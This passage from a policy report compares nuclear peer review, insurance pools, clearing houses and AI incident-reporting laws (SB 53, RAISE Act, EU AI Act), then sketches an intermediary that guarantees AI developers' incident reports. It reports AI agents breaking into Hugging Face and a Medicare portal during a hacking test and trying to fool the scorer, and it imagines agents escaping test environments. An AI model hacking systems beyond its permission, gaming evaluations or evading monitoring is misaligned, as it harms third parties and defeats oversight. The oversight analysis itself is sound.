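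The closure gave INPO a chance to confront the company's management. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent Philadelphia Electric a scathing letter that blamed senior management for the plant's problems and called the recovery efforts inadequate. The company's chief executive and its president both left soon afterwards. The NRC let the plant restart in 1989 under new managers.

Rees treats the case as a sign of how much influence the institute had gained, and few trade bodies have helped push out the head of a member company. But INPO had known about the poor standards for years without being able to make the company change, and it hadn't made its concerns public. A regulator acting on a tip took the decisive step. If SAFA had discovered that OpenAI was reading its monitoring alerts too slowly, it would have been in the position INPO was in before March 1987, with good information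 but no way to act on it except persuasion.

### Paying for another company's accident

Operators also have a financial interest in one another's conduct. Most insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer, owned by its customers. NEIL covers damage to a plant and some of the cost of buying electricity while the plant is closed. If claims exceed its funds, it can bill its members for more money. It has required members to belong to INPO and has taken INPO's ratings into account when setting premiums, so a bad inspection can raise a company's premiums even if it has not had an accident.

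Harm to the public is covered not by NEIL but under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which combines private liability insurance with payments from the whole industry. Since Congress amended the act in 1975, every operator has had to contribute after a serious accident at any reactor. The first $500 million now comes from the damaged plant's own insurance. Beyond that, each reactor's owner can owe up to about $158 million per accident, at no more than about $25 million a year. Across 95 reactors, that comes to about $15 billion.

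If an accident caused $5.5 billion of harm to the public, the plant's insurance would pay the first $500 million, and reactor owners would split the remaining $5 billion, at about $53 million per reactor. A company with 20 reactors would owe over $1 billion for an accident at another company's plant, which gives it a good reason to lend INPO its best inspectors.

The company that caused the accident also pays only $53 million for its one reactor, or about 1% of the shared bill. This creates *moral hazard*, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the cost. The effect is probably small in nuclear power, because the company would lose a reactor worth billions and NEIL would not cover the full loss. An AI developer whose agents break into other people's systems may lose nothing of its own, so the same scheme would need to charge the company at fault a larger share.

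The NRC can compel operators to act, which financial pressure and embarrassment could not do. It licenses every reactor, keeps its own inspectors at each plant and can order a shutdown. People in the industry described it to Rees as the gorilla in the closet, whose presence made INPO's advice much harder to ignore. The NRC also publishes most of its findings, so people who can't see INPO's ratings have another source of information. The chemical industry's self-regulation programme, which for years had no outside inspections, has a much weaker record.

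### How much safer the plants became

American reactors improved after 1979. In 1980 the average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by 1990 it had fewer than two. Reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. None has since had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island.

It is much harder to tell how far INPO was responsible. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare. The NRC tightened its rules over the same period, and many reactors were new in 1980 and still had early faults to fix. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that selling plants to competitive power companies, and bringing more of them under the same owners, had raised output by about 10%, which would explain part of the later improvement. INPO's secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether plants with poor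 ratings improved faster than others.

Both layers of inspection can fail at once. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the site of the 1977 near miss, found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid. Only a thin inner lining was holding back the high-pressure coolant. Both INPO and the NRC had visited the plant during the years the corrosion was growing.

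### Which conditions AI developers meet

AI already has some of the conditions that made INPO possible. Developers have plenty of money for inspections, and one developer's failure hurts the others. Anthropic's Dario Amodei cited OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face when he called in September for slower development, and he proposed giving outside evaluators permanent access to laboratories, according to Fladgate. There are only a handful of leading companies, so their chief executives could easily meet once a year and look at each other's ratings.

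The table compares the other conditions.

| Condition | Nuclear operators after 1979 | Frontier AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Every American operator | SAFA has three founders, and Meta would be outside the first round |
| Competition | Most companies had a local monopoly | They compete for the same customers and staff |
| Shared losses | Mutual insurer and Price-Anderson payments | No equivalent |
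| Regulator | Can close any plant | No American agency has a comparable licensing power |
| Agreed good practice | Much of it from the navy's nuclear programme | Still disputed, and changing quickly |

Competition may be the hardest of these to overcome. A utility in Ohio lost nothing when an inspector from Georgia learned how it trained its operators, because the two companies had different customers. An engineer from Google who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would see training methods that are very valuable to Google. SAFA could hire permanent inspectors and bar them from joining a rival for a time, but it would then lose the visiting peers who take good practices back to their own companies.

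Shared liability would be easier to copy, but it would require a law. If six developers split a $5 billion loss equally, each would owe about $830 million, so each would have a much larger stake in a rival's conduct than the owner of a single reactor does. They might also demand to see each other's incident reports. Congress would have to decide whether a small developer should pay as much as Google, and whether companies that had refused inspections should pay more.

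A developer outside the scheme can cause an accident that damages everyone in it. Nuclear operators faced this problem after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which happened at a Soviet plant that INPO couldn't inspect. In May 1989, before the Cold War ended, Soviet and Western operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Its peer reviews of plants began only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Political rivalry alone therefore doesn't rule out a common body with Chinese AI developers, but its members could take much longer to agree to inspect one another.

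The lack of agreed standards would limit what inspectors could say about a model's hidden goals or its behaviour in unfamiliar situations, but they could still assess the ordinary failures behind the 2026 breaches. They could test whether an evaluation environment can reach the internet, ask who reads the monitoring alerts, and stage a harmless escape to see how long the company takes to notice.

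## Who answers for a report: handing over a legal duty to inform

A developer that passes every inspection must still report incidents to the authorities. The main laws that place this duty on developers are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Illinois has a law similar to California's, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

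The table shows where reports go, how quickly developers must send them and the possible penalties for failure. The fourth row applies each deadline to the Hugging Face breach, as if the breach had qualified and every rule had been in force. The deadlines are counted from 20 July, when OpenAI found evidence implicating its own agents.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
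| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, under a voluntary code |
| Hugging Face breach | 4 August | 23 July | 25 July |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

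### What California and New York require

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Four kinds of event count as a *critical safety incident*:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the bar for catastrophe at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
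- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The last kind needs no victim, so the law covers one type of near miss. The exclusion for safety evaluations applies only to this kind, and only to evaluations designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI designed its July test to elicit hacking, and its agents tried to fool the scorer, so the exclusion may not be why the law didn't cover the breach. The behaviour would also have had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and state officials judged that the breach fell below the reporting threshold.

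If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has only 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The ordinary report is short, with the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. That may be enough to start an official response, but another developer would learn little from it about how to avoid the same failure.

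Every frontier developer must report, but the attorney general can seek a fine only from those whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with a very capable model but little revenue could ignore the duty without risking this fine.

California may soon tighten these rules. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", Jefferson Public Radio reported. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations on 18 November. They would broaden reporting and, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

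The wording of any new trigger will affect which incidents it covers. Engadget quotes OpenAI's suggestion that developers monitor for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That wording would cover the Hugging Face breach, but perhaps not the Medicare one, because the portal held only aggregate figures.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces the original bill's wider trigger with California's four kinds of incident, so a breach like the one at Hugging Face would probably fall outside this law too. But the new office can consider further reporting requirements and might be able to fill some gaps without another law.

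New York's 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. Both give a developer with poor monitoring more time to report, unlike the brokerage industry's "should have known" rule.

### What the EU requires

The EU's duty applies to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. The AI Act presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must report serious incidents and possible remedies without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

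An incident can count as serious if it involves a single death; serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so there is some doubt about whether it covers incidents involving unreleased models.

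The Act sets no number of days for reporting, but a developer that signs the accompanying Code of Practice has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, the developer then sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Its reports must include the chain of events, the model's role in them and an analysis of the root cause, so they should contain much more of what other developers need than California's form does.

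The code also requires developers to look for incidents. They must follow news reports, research and incident databases, and give users and other companies a clear way to contact them.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Meta still has the duty under the Act but must show its compliance another way. The Commission gained the power to fine these providers on 2 August 2026, 20 days after the Hugging Face breach ended. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million, which is far more likely to influence a large developer than California's $1 million.

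### Filing a report for someone else

A third party could file the report as the developer's *agent*, much as an accountant files a company's tax return. Neither American law mentions agents, but companies ordinarily act through them. An agent serving several developers could track the different deadlines and know which official to contact. It might have prevented OpenAI from sending the Medicare warning to an inbox for public tip-offs.

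A developer that reports through an agent would still owe the report. Suppose it discovers a reportable incident in California on 1 March, tells its agent on 14 March, and the agent files on 20 March. The deadline was 16 March, so the state can seek a penalty from the developer. If the agent was too slow, the developer might recover some money from it under their contract, but that would be a separate dispute.

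An intermediary could also report in its own name, which would be useful if a member refused to report. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes an online portal through which developers and the public can report critical safety incidents confidentially. But the state must review developers' reports and may choose whether to review the public's, and a report from an outsider doesn't discharge the developer's duty.

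### Sharing liability

With *shared liability*, the authorities could pursue the third party as well as the developer. Neither state law provides for this, since the penalties for failing to report apply only to large frontier developers. The third party could promise to reimburse the developer's fine, but the state would still collect it from the developer, and a court might refuse to enforce the promise.

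A clause in the RAISE Act preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or company was responsible for harm from an incident. This could help OpenAI in a dispute over who should pay for damage, but it doesn't excuse OpenAI from reporting the incident.

EU law on medical devices shows how an intermediary can share legal responsibility. A manufacturer from outside the EU must have a European representative. If the manufacturer breaks its main obligations, both are liable for defective devices, and an injured patient can claim the full amount from either. The representative therefore has a strong reason to check the manufacturer's work before agreeing to act for it. This liability covers harm from the device, but legislators could apply the same principle to failures to report incidents.

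### Replacing the developer

*Replacement* goes further by making the third party the only one that owes the report. A developer and an intermediary can't arrange this by contract, because the developer owes the report to the state, and a contract can't cancel a duty owed to someone who never agreed to the contract. Financial clearing houses can replace a party to a trade through *novation*, in which new contracts take the place of the original one, but the traders consent to this.

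SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. The White House task force's demand for incident reports might eventually lead to such a rule. A developer that chose this option would report to the federal government instead, but it would still be legally required to report, and breaking the federal rule would also violate California law. New York has a similar option and would require the developer to send the state a copy of each report at the same time.

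### Europe's authorised representative

The AI Act gives a third party a larger role but doesn't transfer the duty. A developer based outside the EU must appoint an *authorised representative* in the EU, in writing, before putting a general-purpose model on the European market. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk.

The representative checks that the developer has prepared the required technical documents and met its other obligations, which for the riskiest models include reporting incidents. It keeps a copy of the documents for ten years after the model's release, gives the AI Office information on request and cooperates with any action the authorities take. Officials can contact the representative as well as the developer, or instead of the developer.

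That last power affects only who answers the authorities' questions. The developer must still assess and reduce the model's risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The Act's fines for general-purpose models also fall on the provider, so the representative has less at stake than its counterpart for medical devices.

The representative's main leverage is the threat to resign, which would be a conspicuous warning to regulators. If it has reason to believe the developer is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and immediately tell the AI Office why. But the representative depends heavily on what the developer shows it. If a representative had asked OpenAI in July about incidents in Australia, OpenAI could honestly have answered that it knew of none, because its security team had probably not yet found the Medicare breach.

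### How banks took over their clients' reports

EU financial law provides a real example of a transferred reporting duty. A *derivative* is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an exchange rate. After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU required both parties to a derivative to report it to a *trade repository*, a database that supervisors can search. A manufacturer that made a few currency contracts a year therefore had to report them, as did its bank.

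The EU amended the rules in 2019. Since 18 June 2020, a financial firm that trades derivatives with a non-financial company away from an exchange has been solely responsible and legally liable for reporting both sides of the trade, and for the accuracy of the reports. The change applies if the company's derivative positions stay below set thresholds.

The client still has to supply any details that the bank can't reasonably be expected to have, and is responsible for their accuracy. For example, a Belgian chocolate maker might agree to buy $10 million from its bank in three months to pay for cocoa. The bank knows the amount, exchange rate and date. It may not know whether the contract protects the company against a business risk or is a bet on the dollar, so the company has to tell the bank. The company must also keep its *legal entity identifier*, a code that identifies it in the database,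 up to date.

The bank is at fault if it enters the wrong exchange rate or misses the deadline, which is the next working day. The chocolate maker is responsible if it wrongly tells the bank that a bet is a hedge, but if it gives the correct answer and the bank records it incorrectly, the bank is at fault.

The same regulation distinguishes transferring the duty from ordinary delegation, in which a larger company can pay its bank to file reports but remains liable for them. A small client that already has its own reporting system can keep the duty by telling the bank in advance.

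If the bank is outside the EU, the client generally keeps the duty unless the EU has recognised the other country's rules as equivalent and the bank has reported there. Without this rule, European supervisors would be relying on a firm they couldn't punish.

The transfer also removes a check on errors. When each party wrote its own report, a mismatch could reveal a mistake. Now the bank reports for both, and an error in its records can appear on both sides. AI regulators would lose a similar check if one intermediary reported for both a developer and its victim. In July, Hugging Face made the breach public in a separate account before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

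### Who has enough information to be liable

The European rule works because the bank took part in the trade and already has most of the facts. The bank can also refuse to trade with a client that won't supply the rest. An intermediary between AI developers has neither advantage unless the law or its contracts provide it.

The closest match to the bank may be a developer reporting for its business customers. If a small hospital's agent broke into another organisation's system, the developer running the underlying model might have the prompts and the agent's actions in its logs. The hospital would supply details of what happened on its own computers. This arrangement would make reporting easier for thousands of companies that use AI, but it wouldn't help with a developer's internal incidents.

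Even a developer may know too little to report fully once someone else has changed its model. When Hochul approved the original RAISE Act, she described an agreement that a developer could state the limits of its knowledge in its report if an unaffiliated company had modified the model (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The final law's reporting section doesn't repeat this, but any rule that makes one company report on another's systems needs a similar provision.

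When an incident happens inside an AI developer, its cloud provider might notice traffic leaving a test environment that should have been sealed. But the provider usually wouldn't know what the researchers had asked the model to do or which safeguards they had switched off. If legislators made the provider liable for a full report, it would need access to the developer's records of both. Developers would resist, especially because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell both cloud services and competing models.

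A verifier with permanent access would be better placed to answer for a report. California's November recommendations would require licensed verifiers to test models continually and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The legislature would have to approve this, and could then fairly penalise a verifier for concealing a failure or for missing one that a competent search of the available records would have revealed. Penalising a verifier for missing a failure in records the developer had hidden would be much harder to justify.

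The verifier would also need to be able to insist on seeing those records. Rif Saurous of METR told a California hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers that hire them, CalMatters reports. The recommendations suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself, which would make it easier for them to press a developer for missing records.

Even with full access, a verifier would have had to find the Medicare breach among the same billions of runs that OpenAI's security team searched.

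## Central counterparties: taking over members' obligations and absorbing defaults

An intermediary that guarantees developers' reports needs a way to honour that guarantee when a developer fails to deliver. Clearing houses have dealt with a similar problem in finance for more than a century. A central counterparty can meet its obligations when a member can't pay because it collects several layers of money in advance.

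### From admission to default

A clearing house has to cover its members' defaults, so it first checks that applicants have enough money and competent staff. EU rules require it to keep checking after admission and to do a full review at least once a year.

The clearing house then takes over members' trades by novation. Suppose a power company agrees to sell electricity to a steelmaker next March for €1 million. That contract is replaced by two new ones, in which the power company sells to the clearing house for €1 million and the clearing house sells to the steelmaker at the same price. If the steelmaker goes bankrupt, the power company still gets its money. The Bank of England's *Central counterparties* describes this as effectively guaranteeing what both sides owe.

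Because the clearing house buys and sells the same thing at the same price, it normally loses nothing when prices move. But if a member defaults, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Central Counterparty Margin Frameworks* (2017), the clearing house must still honour its contracts with the surviving members, and it loses money if prices move against it before it can dispose of the defaulter's contracts.

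Because every trade runs through it, the clearing house can also cancel debts against each other, which is called *netting*. Suppose A owes B €10 million, B owes C €10 million and C owes A €6 million. Settling these debts separately would take €26 million in payments. Through the clearing house, A pays €4 million, C receives €4 million, and B pays nothing because it owes as much as it is owed. The Bank for International Settlements' *Central clearing* explains that each member is left with a single exposure, to the clearing house. Steigerwald adds in *Central Counterparty Clearing* that novation provides a basis for collecting collateral and sharing losses.

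That collateral is called *margin*. When a member's contracts lose value, it pays the loss in cash, usually within a day (variation margin). The clearing house also holds a standing deposit from each member (initial margin) to cover further losses that could build up if the member stopped paying. Members also contribute to a shared *default fund*. In the EU, the fund must be able to withstand the default of the member with the largest exposure, or of the second- and third-largest together if that would cost more.

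If a member can't meet a demand for margin, the clearing house declares it in default and usually auctions its contracts to other members, who want to be paid for taking on losing positions. Different pools of money then absorb the cost in a fixed order, called the default waterfall. *Regulation (EU) No 648/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) sets this order. The table applies it to a hypothetical loss of 100.

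| Source of money | Pays | Loss still uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| The defaulter's margin | 60 | 40 |
| The defaulter's contribution to the default fund | 10 | 30 |
| The clearing house's own capital | 5 | 25 |
| Other members' contributions to the fund | 25 | 0 |

The other members pay a quarter of the loss although they did nothing wrong. If the clearing house had collected 80 in margin instead of 60, they would have paid only 5. The clearing house uses its own capital before theirs, partly to give it a reason to set margin carefully. It may never use the margin of members that haven't defaulted, but if the fund runs out it can usually bill them for more, up to a limit.

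### One trader's default at Nasdaq

In September 2018, a single trader caused a loss for the other members of Nasdaq Clearing, a Swedish central counterparty. Einar Aas, a Norwegian who traded on his own account, had bet that Nordic and German electricity prices would move closer together. According to *Deconstructing a Default* (2018), published by the derivatives trade body FIA, the gap between them widened by €5.56 on 10 September, but the largest daily change since 2011 had been €1.60. Nasdaq demanded more margin that day. Aas couldn't pay in full, and Nasdaq declared him in default the next morning.

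Nasdaq then held an auction among four other members for contracts that would offset Aas's. The winning bid left a loss of €114 million beyond the collateral he had provided, according to BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018).

| Layer | What it paid |
|---|---|
| Aas's collateral | All of it, an undisclosed amount |
| Nasdaq's own capital | €7 million |
| Other members' default fund | €107 million of the €166 million available |
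| Further Nasdaq capital and a general default fund | Nothing |

The guarantee held, and no public money was needed. But the other members paid 94% of the loss that remained after Aas's collateral ran out. Chris Perkins of Citigroup, whose bank belongs to many clearing houses, complained, "That's not defaulter pays." Gulf Times' *Nasdaq restores Nordic clearing buffer after power* reports that members also had to refill the fund by a deadline or face default themselves. They had done so by 17 September. Nasdaq later paid them about €20 million and put their final losses at SEK 250 million to 350 million, or roughly €25 million to €35 million.

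The loss could easily have gone further down the waterfall. Reuters' *High stakes* (2018) reported that the fund had held €74 million in March. Nasdaq had raised it to €133 million in June and to €166 million on 1 September, nine days before prices jumped. At the March level, the fund and Nasdaq's first €7 million would have fallen €33 million short of covering the loss.

A much bigger default had cost other members nothing. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, a London clearing house had to unwind 66,390 of its interest rate trades, with a face value of $9 trillion. Doing so used only about a third of Lehman's margin. BIS explains that Lehman's portfolio was fairly balanced and part of an even larger market, whereas Aas had one concentrated bet in a small market that had been shrinking for years.

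Nasdaq's margin rules took too little account of that difference. Nasdaq based margin on the previous year's price movements and gave Aas a 50% discount because Nordic and German prices usually moved together. That relationship broke down on 10 September. Nasdaq also charged him nothing extra for the size of his position. Hester Serafini of ICE Clear U.S., a rival clearing house, said with hindsight that her firm's surcharge for size would have covered the loss.

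Nasdaq also vetted its members poorly. Finansinspektionen, the Swedish financial regulator, found in *Warning and administrative fine* (2021) that Nasdaq had required the same minimum capital from every member in a category, regardless of the risks each one took. Staff were supposed to check that members had "suitable" organisation and "sufficient" competence, but no document defined those terms. Before late 2018, Nasdaq didn't review members' operational capacity after admitting them, and its yearly check of their finances relied on their latest annual reports. Aas was the only individual among its clearing members.

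The regulator fined Nasdaq SEK 300 million, and an appeal court cut the fine to SEK 250 million, according to Finansinspektionen's *Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine*. The case also involved an error in calculating margin, but Finansinspektionen (2021) clarified that it had not established a link between that error and the losses.

An AI intermediary that vetted developers mainly when they joined, as the Frontier Model Forum does, could repeat this mistake. A member could start running much more dangerous tests of its agents without anyone asking it for stronger safeguards.

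According to *The aftershocks of Einar Aas*, Nasdaq was also slow to tell other clearing houses about the default, and they accused it of breaking a "gentlemen's agreement" to share such news. It probably wanted to avoid moving the market. Even an institution set up to guarantee its members' obligations may withhold information when sharing it is against its interests.

### What an AI version might look like

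Suppose six AI developers set up an intermediary that guarantees their incident reports. No AI body works this way, and the amounts are invented.

1. The intermediary vets each developer before admission and regularly afterwards. It asks for a larger deposit from one that runs riskier tests.
2. Each developer promises the intermediary a report on every incident or near miss within four business days. The intermediary promises the other five that they will receive it. These are private contracts, so the developer's legal duties to governments stay where they are.
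3. Each developer deposits $50 million and pays $10 million into a common fund. The intermediary puts up $5 million of its own.
4. Each developer sends an encrypted copy of its agents' logs every day. The intermediary holds one key and an outside trustee holds another, and they can read the logs only by using both.
5. The intermediary may inspect a member at short notice and compare its logs with its reports.

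In March, agents at developer A escape through a flaw in widely used testing software. They do no damage, and A tells nobody. In May, agents at developer B escape through the same flaw and disable a hospital group's computers, at a cost of $80 million. B reports the incident. The intermediary and the trustee then search all six developers' logs for signs of the same flaw and discover the escape at A.

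The intermediary reconstructs A's missing report from the logs, sends it to the other members and takes A's deposit. It suspends A from receiving reports until A has paid a new deposit and passed an inspection. If A had reported in March, B could have closed the hole, so the intermediary also compensates the hospitals. A's deposit provides $50 million, A's share of the fund $10 million and the intermediary's capital $5 million. The other five members, including B, each pay $3 million to cover the remaining $15 million.

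The sealed logs could be useful even when nobody has broken a promise. After the Hugging Face breach, an intermediary holding every major developer's logs could have searched them for connections to Hugging Face's servers. If the logs recorded those connections, the intermediary might have identified OpenAI's agents days before OpenAI did.

### How large the deposit must be

Suppose a developer would save $10 million by hiding an incident, and the intermediary detects one hidden incident in four. If the developer loses its deposit whenever it is caught, its average loss from hiding an incident is a quarter of the deposit. Silence stops paying when

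¼ × deposit > $10 million, so the deposit must exceed $40 million.

In general, the minimum deposit is the saving divided by the chance of detection. If inspections caught half of all hidden incidents, the minimum would fall to $20 million, and if they caught only one in ten, it would rise to $100 million. This calculation assumes that a developer keeps its $10 million saving even when caught. If exposure brings the same lawsuits and embarrassment as reporting would have, the deposit needs to exceed only $30 million.

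By comparison, California's maximum fine of $1 million would cost a silent developer $250,000 on average at the same chance of detection.

A single deposit is less of a deterrent when a developer has several incidents to hide. Suppose it hides five, saving $50 million in total, and each has a one-in-four chance of coming to light. The chance that at least one comes to light is about 76%. If the developer can lose only one deposit of $40 million, its average loss is about $31 million, so hiding all five is profitable. The intermediary would need to charge for each hidden incident and make members top up their deposits, much as a clearing house demands more margin when a position grows.

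American courts often refuse to enforce a contractual payment that far exceeds a reasonable estimate of the harm from breaking the contract. If A's silence had harmed nobody, a court might treat the loss of $50 million as an unenforceable penalty. Also, a developer would lose its deposit only for failing to report incidents it knew about, so the safest way to keep the deposit would be not to look for incidents. To prevent this, the intermediary would need something like the brokerage industry's "should have known" rule.

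### Why a missing report is harder to replace than money

When Aas defaulted, four other members could bid to take the opposite side of his contracts, but no other member could supply developer A's missing facts. Compensation may help the hospitals, but it won't help the other developers close the hole.

The sealed logs are meant to solve this by serving as collateral of the same kind as the debt. They would work better for some parts of a report than for others, because logs can show what an agent did but may not show why researchers switched off a safeguard or when a manager learned of the escape. The METR and Redwood Research review of OpenAI's transcripts had a similar gap. A developer could also run a test without recording it properly.

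Drills would show how well staff could reconstruct an incident from the logs. Clearing houses rehearse defaults, and Matthias Graulich of Eurex Clearing recalled that its first "fire drills" were really hard. An AI intermediary could take an incident that a member had already reported, give the logs to staff who had not seen the report, and compare their reconstruction with the report.

A missing report is also harder to notice than a missing payment. Nasdaq knew within a day that Aas hadn't paid, because it had calculated what he owed and asked for it. The other developers don't know that A owes them a report, because they don't know about its incident. Members could sign a monthly statement that they had no further incidents to report. A missing statement would be obvious, and a false one would be easier to punish than silence. But a company that had failed to notice an incident would still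 sign an incorrect statement in good faith.

Netting has no real equivalent either. If developer A owes developer B a report on an escaped agent and B owes A a report on a stolen model, the reports don't cancel out, because each developer needs what the other knows. The intermediary would reduce the number of contracts but not the amount of information it has to deliver.

The intermediary would also struggle to set the deposit. A clearing house can estimate a member's possible losses from daily market prices, and Nasdaq still badly misjudged them even with a year of prices. The chance that a developer is hiding something has no market price, so the intermediary would have to judge it from inspections and from incidents it already knew about.

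### Cover can make members careless

The illustrated design has a serious moral hazard problem. B paid only $3 million of the $80 million in damage that its own agents caused.

Suppose that, before the accident, B could have cut the yearly chance of such an accident from 10% to 4% by spending $4 million a year on better containment. This would prevent an average of $4.8 million of damage a year, so it would be worth buying if B paid for all the damage. If B expects to pay only $3 million of the $80 million, the precaution saves it an average of $180,000 a year, and B has no financial reason to buy it. B would have to pay about $67 million of the damage for the precaution to break even.

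Such limited cover might not attract members. The intermediary could offer more if it required particular precautions and inspected them, or charged careless developers higher fees. Either approach depends heavily on how well it vets. It could also refuse to pay for a member's own negligence, but it would then spend a lot of time arguing about what counts as negligent.

The people who run the intermediary can become careless too if members bear the losses. Nasdaq's €7 million covered only 6% of the loss beyond Aas's collateral. Many clearing members want clearing houses to risk more of their own capital, or *skin in the game*. Graulich objected that putting up 10% of the default fund would take two years of his firm's profits. Terry Duffy, who ran the American exchange group CME, warned of the opposite moral hazard, that members might take risks at the exchange's expense if a large amount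 of its capital were first in line for losses. Both men had a commercial interest in keeping the requirement low. A non-profit AI intermediary would have even less capital to risk, so its managers might need to face other consequences, such as losing their jobs after a failure they should have prevented.

### When the clearing house itself fails

A central counterparty removes many small risks by concentrating them in one place. Nasdaq kept Aas's contracts, along with others that nearly offset them, until June 2019. Nasdaq maintained that this was a perfect hedge, but Finansinspektionen found that it was imperfect and that Nasdaq's own money was exposed. A clearing house that takes on too much risk this way could itself default, which the regulator thought would very probably have a huge effect on the whole financial system.

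Clearing houses have failed before. In October 1987 share prices crashed around the world, and the body that guaranteed trades on Hong Kong's futures exchange could not cover its members' defaults. The exchange closed for several days while the government and banks arranged a rescue loan of HK$2 billion.

An AI intermediary could also fail by losing its members' secrets. The sealed logs would contain details of six developers' experiments and weaknesses, making them extremely attractive to spies. Splitting the keys would help, but an attacker who obtained both could read every member's logs. Developers could instead keep the logs on their own premises and give the intermediary only a *hash* of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This would be much safer and would still let the intermediary detect tampering, but the intermediary couldn't reconstruct a report from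 a file that the developer had deleted.

### Guarantee funds and government indemnity

If A defaulted, the intermediary in this example could pay out at most $115 million, made up of A's $60 million, its own $5 million and the other members' $50 million in the fund. That is well short of California's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. A larger fund would help with medium-sized accidents, but six companies are unlikely to agree to one large enough to cover the worst accidents.

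Policymakers have considered guarantee funds for AI before. In 2017 the European Parliament recommended that the EU consider compulsory insurance for some robots, backed by a fund for damage that no policy covered. It also suggested limiting the liability of manufacturers and owners who paid into the fund, which would attract contributions but give contributors less reason to take care. The European Commission left the fund out of the AI liability rules it proposed in 2022 and later withdrew the proposal.

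A government could act as the last layer by promising an *indemnity*, a commitment to pay the part of a loss above a set amount. The original Price-Anderson Act did this for nuclear power. At the time, reactor operators could buy only $60 million of private insurance, so the government promised up to $500 million more. The operators' shared payments later replaced the federal money, and by 1982 there were enough reactors for the industry to provide the full amount. AI has far fewer companies to share the cost, although the largest are much richer than the average electricity company.

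In 2024 Cristian Trout proposed a compulsory government indemnity for AI developers. Each developer would pay a fee based on its risk, which the government would estimate by surveying experts, including the developers themselves. The survey would use a scoring method that rewards honest answers. The fees would help pay for safety research.

Risk-based fees address moral hazard better than a free guarantee, because a developer that improves its containment pays less. But the fees depend on information that developers may want to hide. An indemnity could help with this if the government covered only incidents that the developer had reported on time, because a developer that stayed silent would risk losing its cover.

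Compensation does little good after the most extreme disasters, because a payment can't restore tens of thousands of lives and a government might not survive to make it. The argument for indemnifying against such disasters therefore depends on whether the indemnity's conditions make them less likely.

### A matchmaker that charges for cooperation

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, June 2026) proposes an intermediary that would fund safety research instead of covering losses. It would match competing developers that could benefit from sharing computing power, data or research not directly related to their rivalry. It would charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on *alignment* research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. The proposal is purely mathematical.

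The underlying model, which Kapelko takes from a 2025 paper by Tan, explains why companies might race to build artificial general intelligence even if they expect to lose by it. Whoever launches first pays a cost I and gets most of the value V, while a rival gets the smaller share S. The launch is safe with probability π. If it isn't safe, both companies suffer damage D. Their expected payoffs are:

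- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

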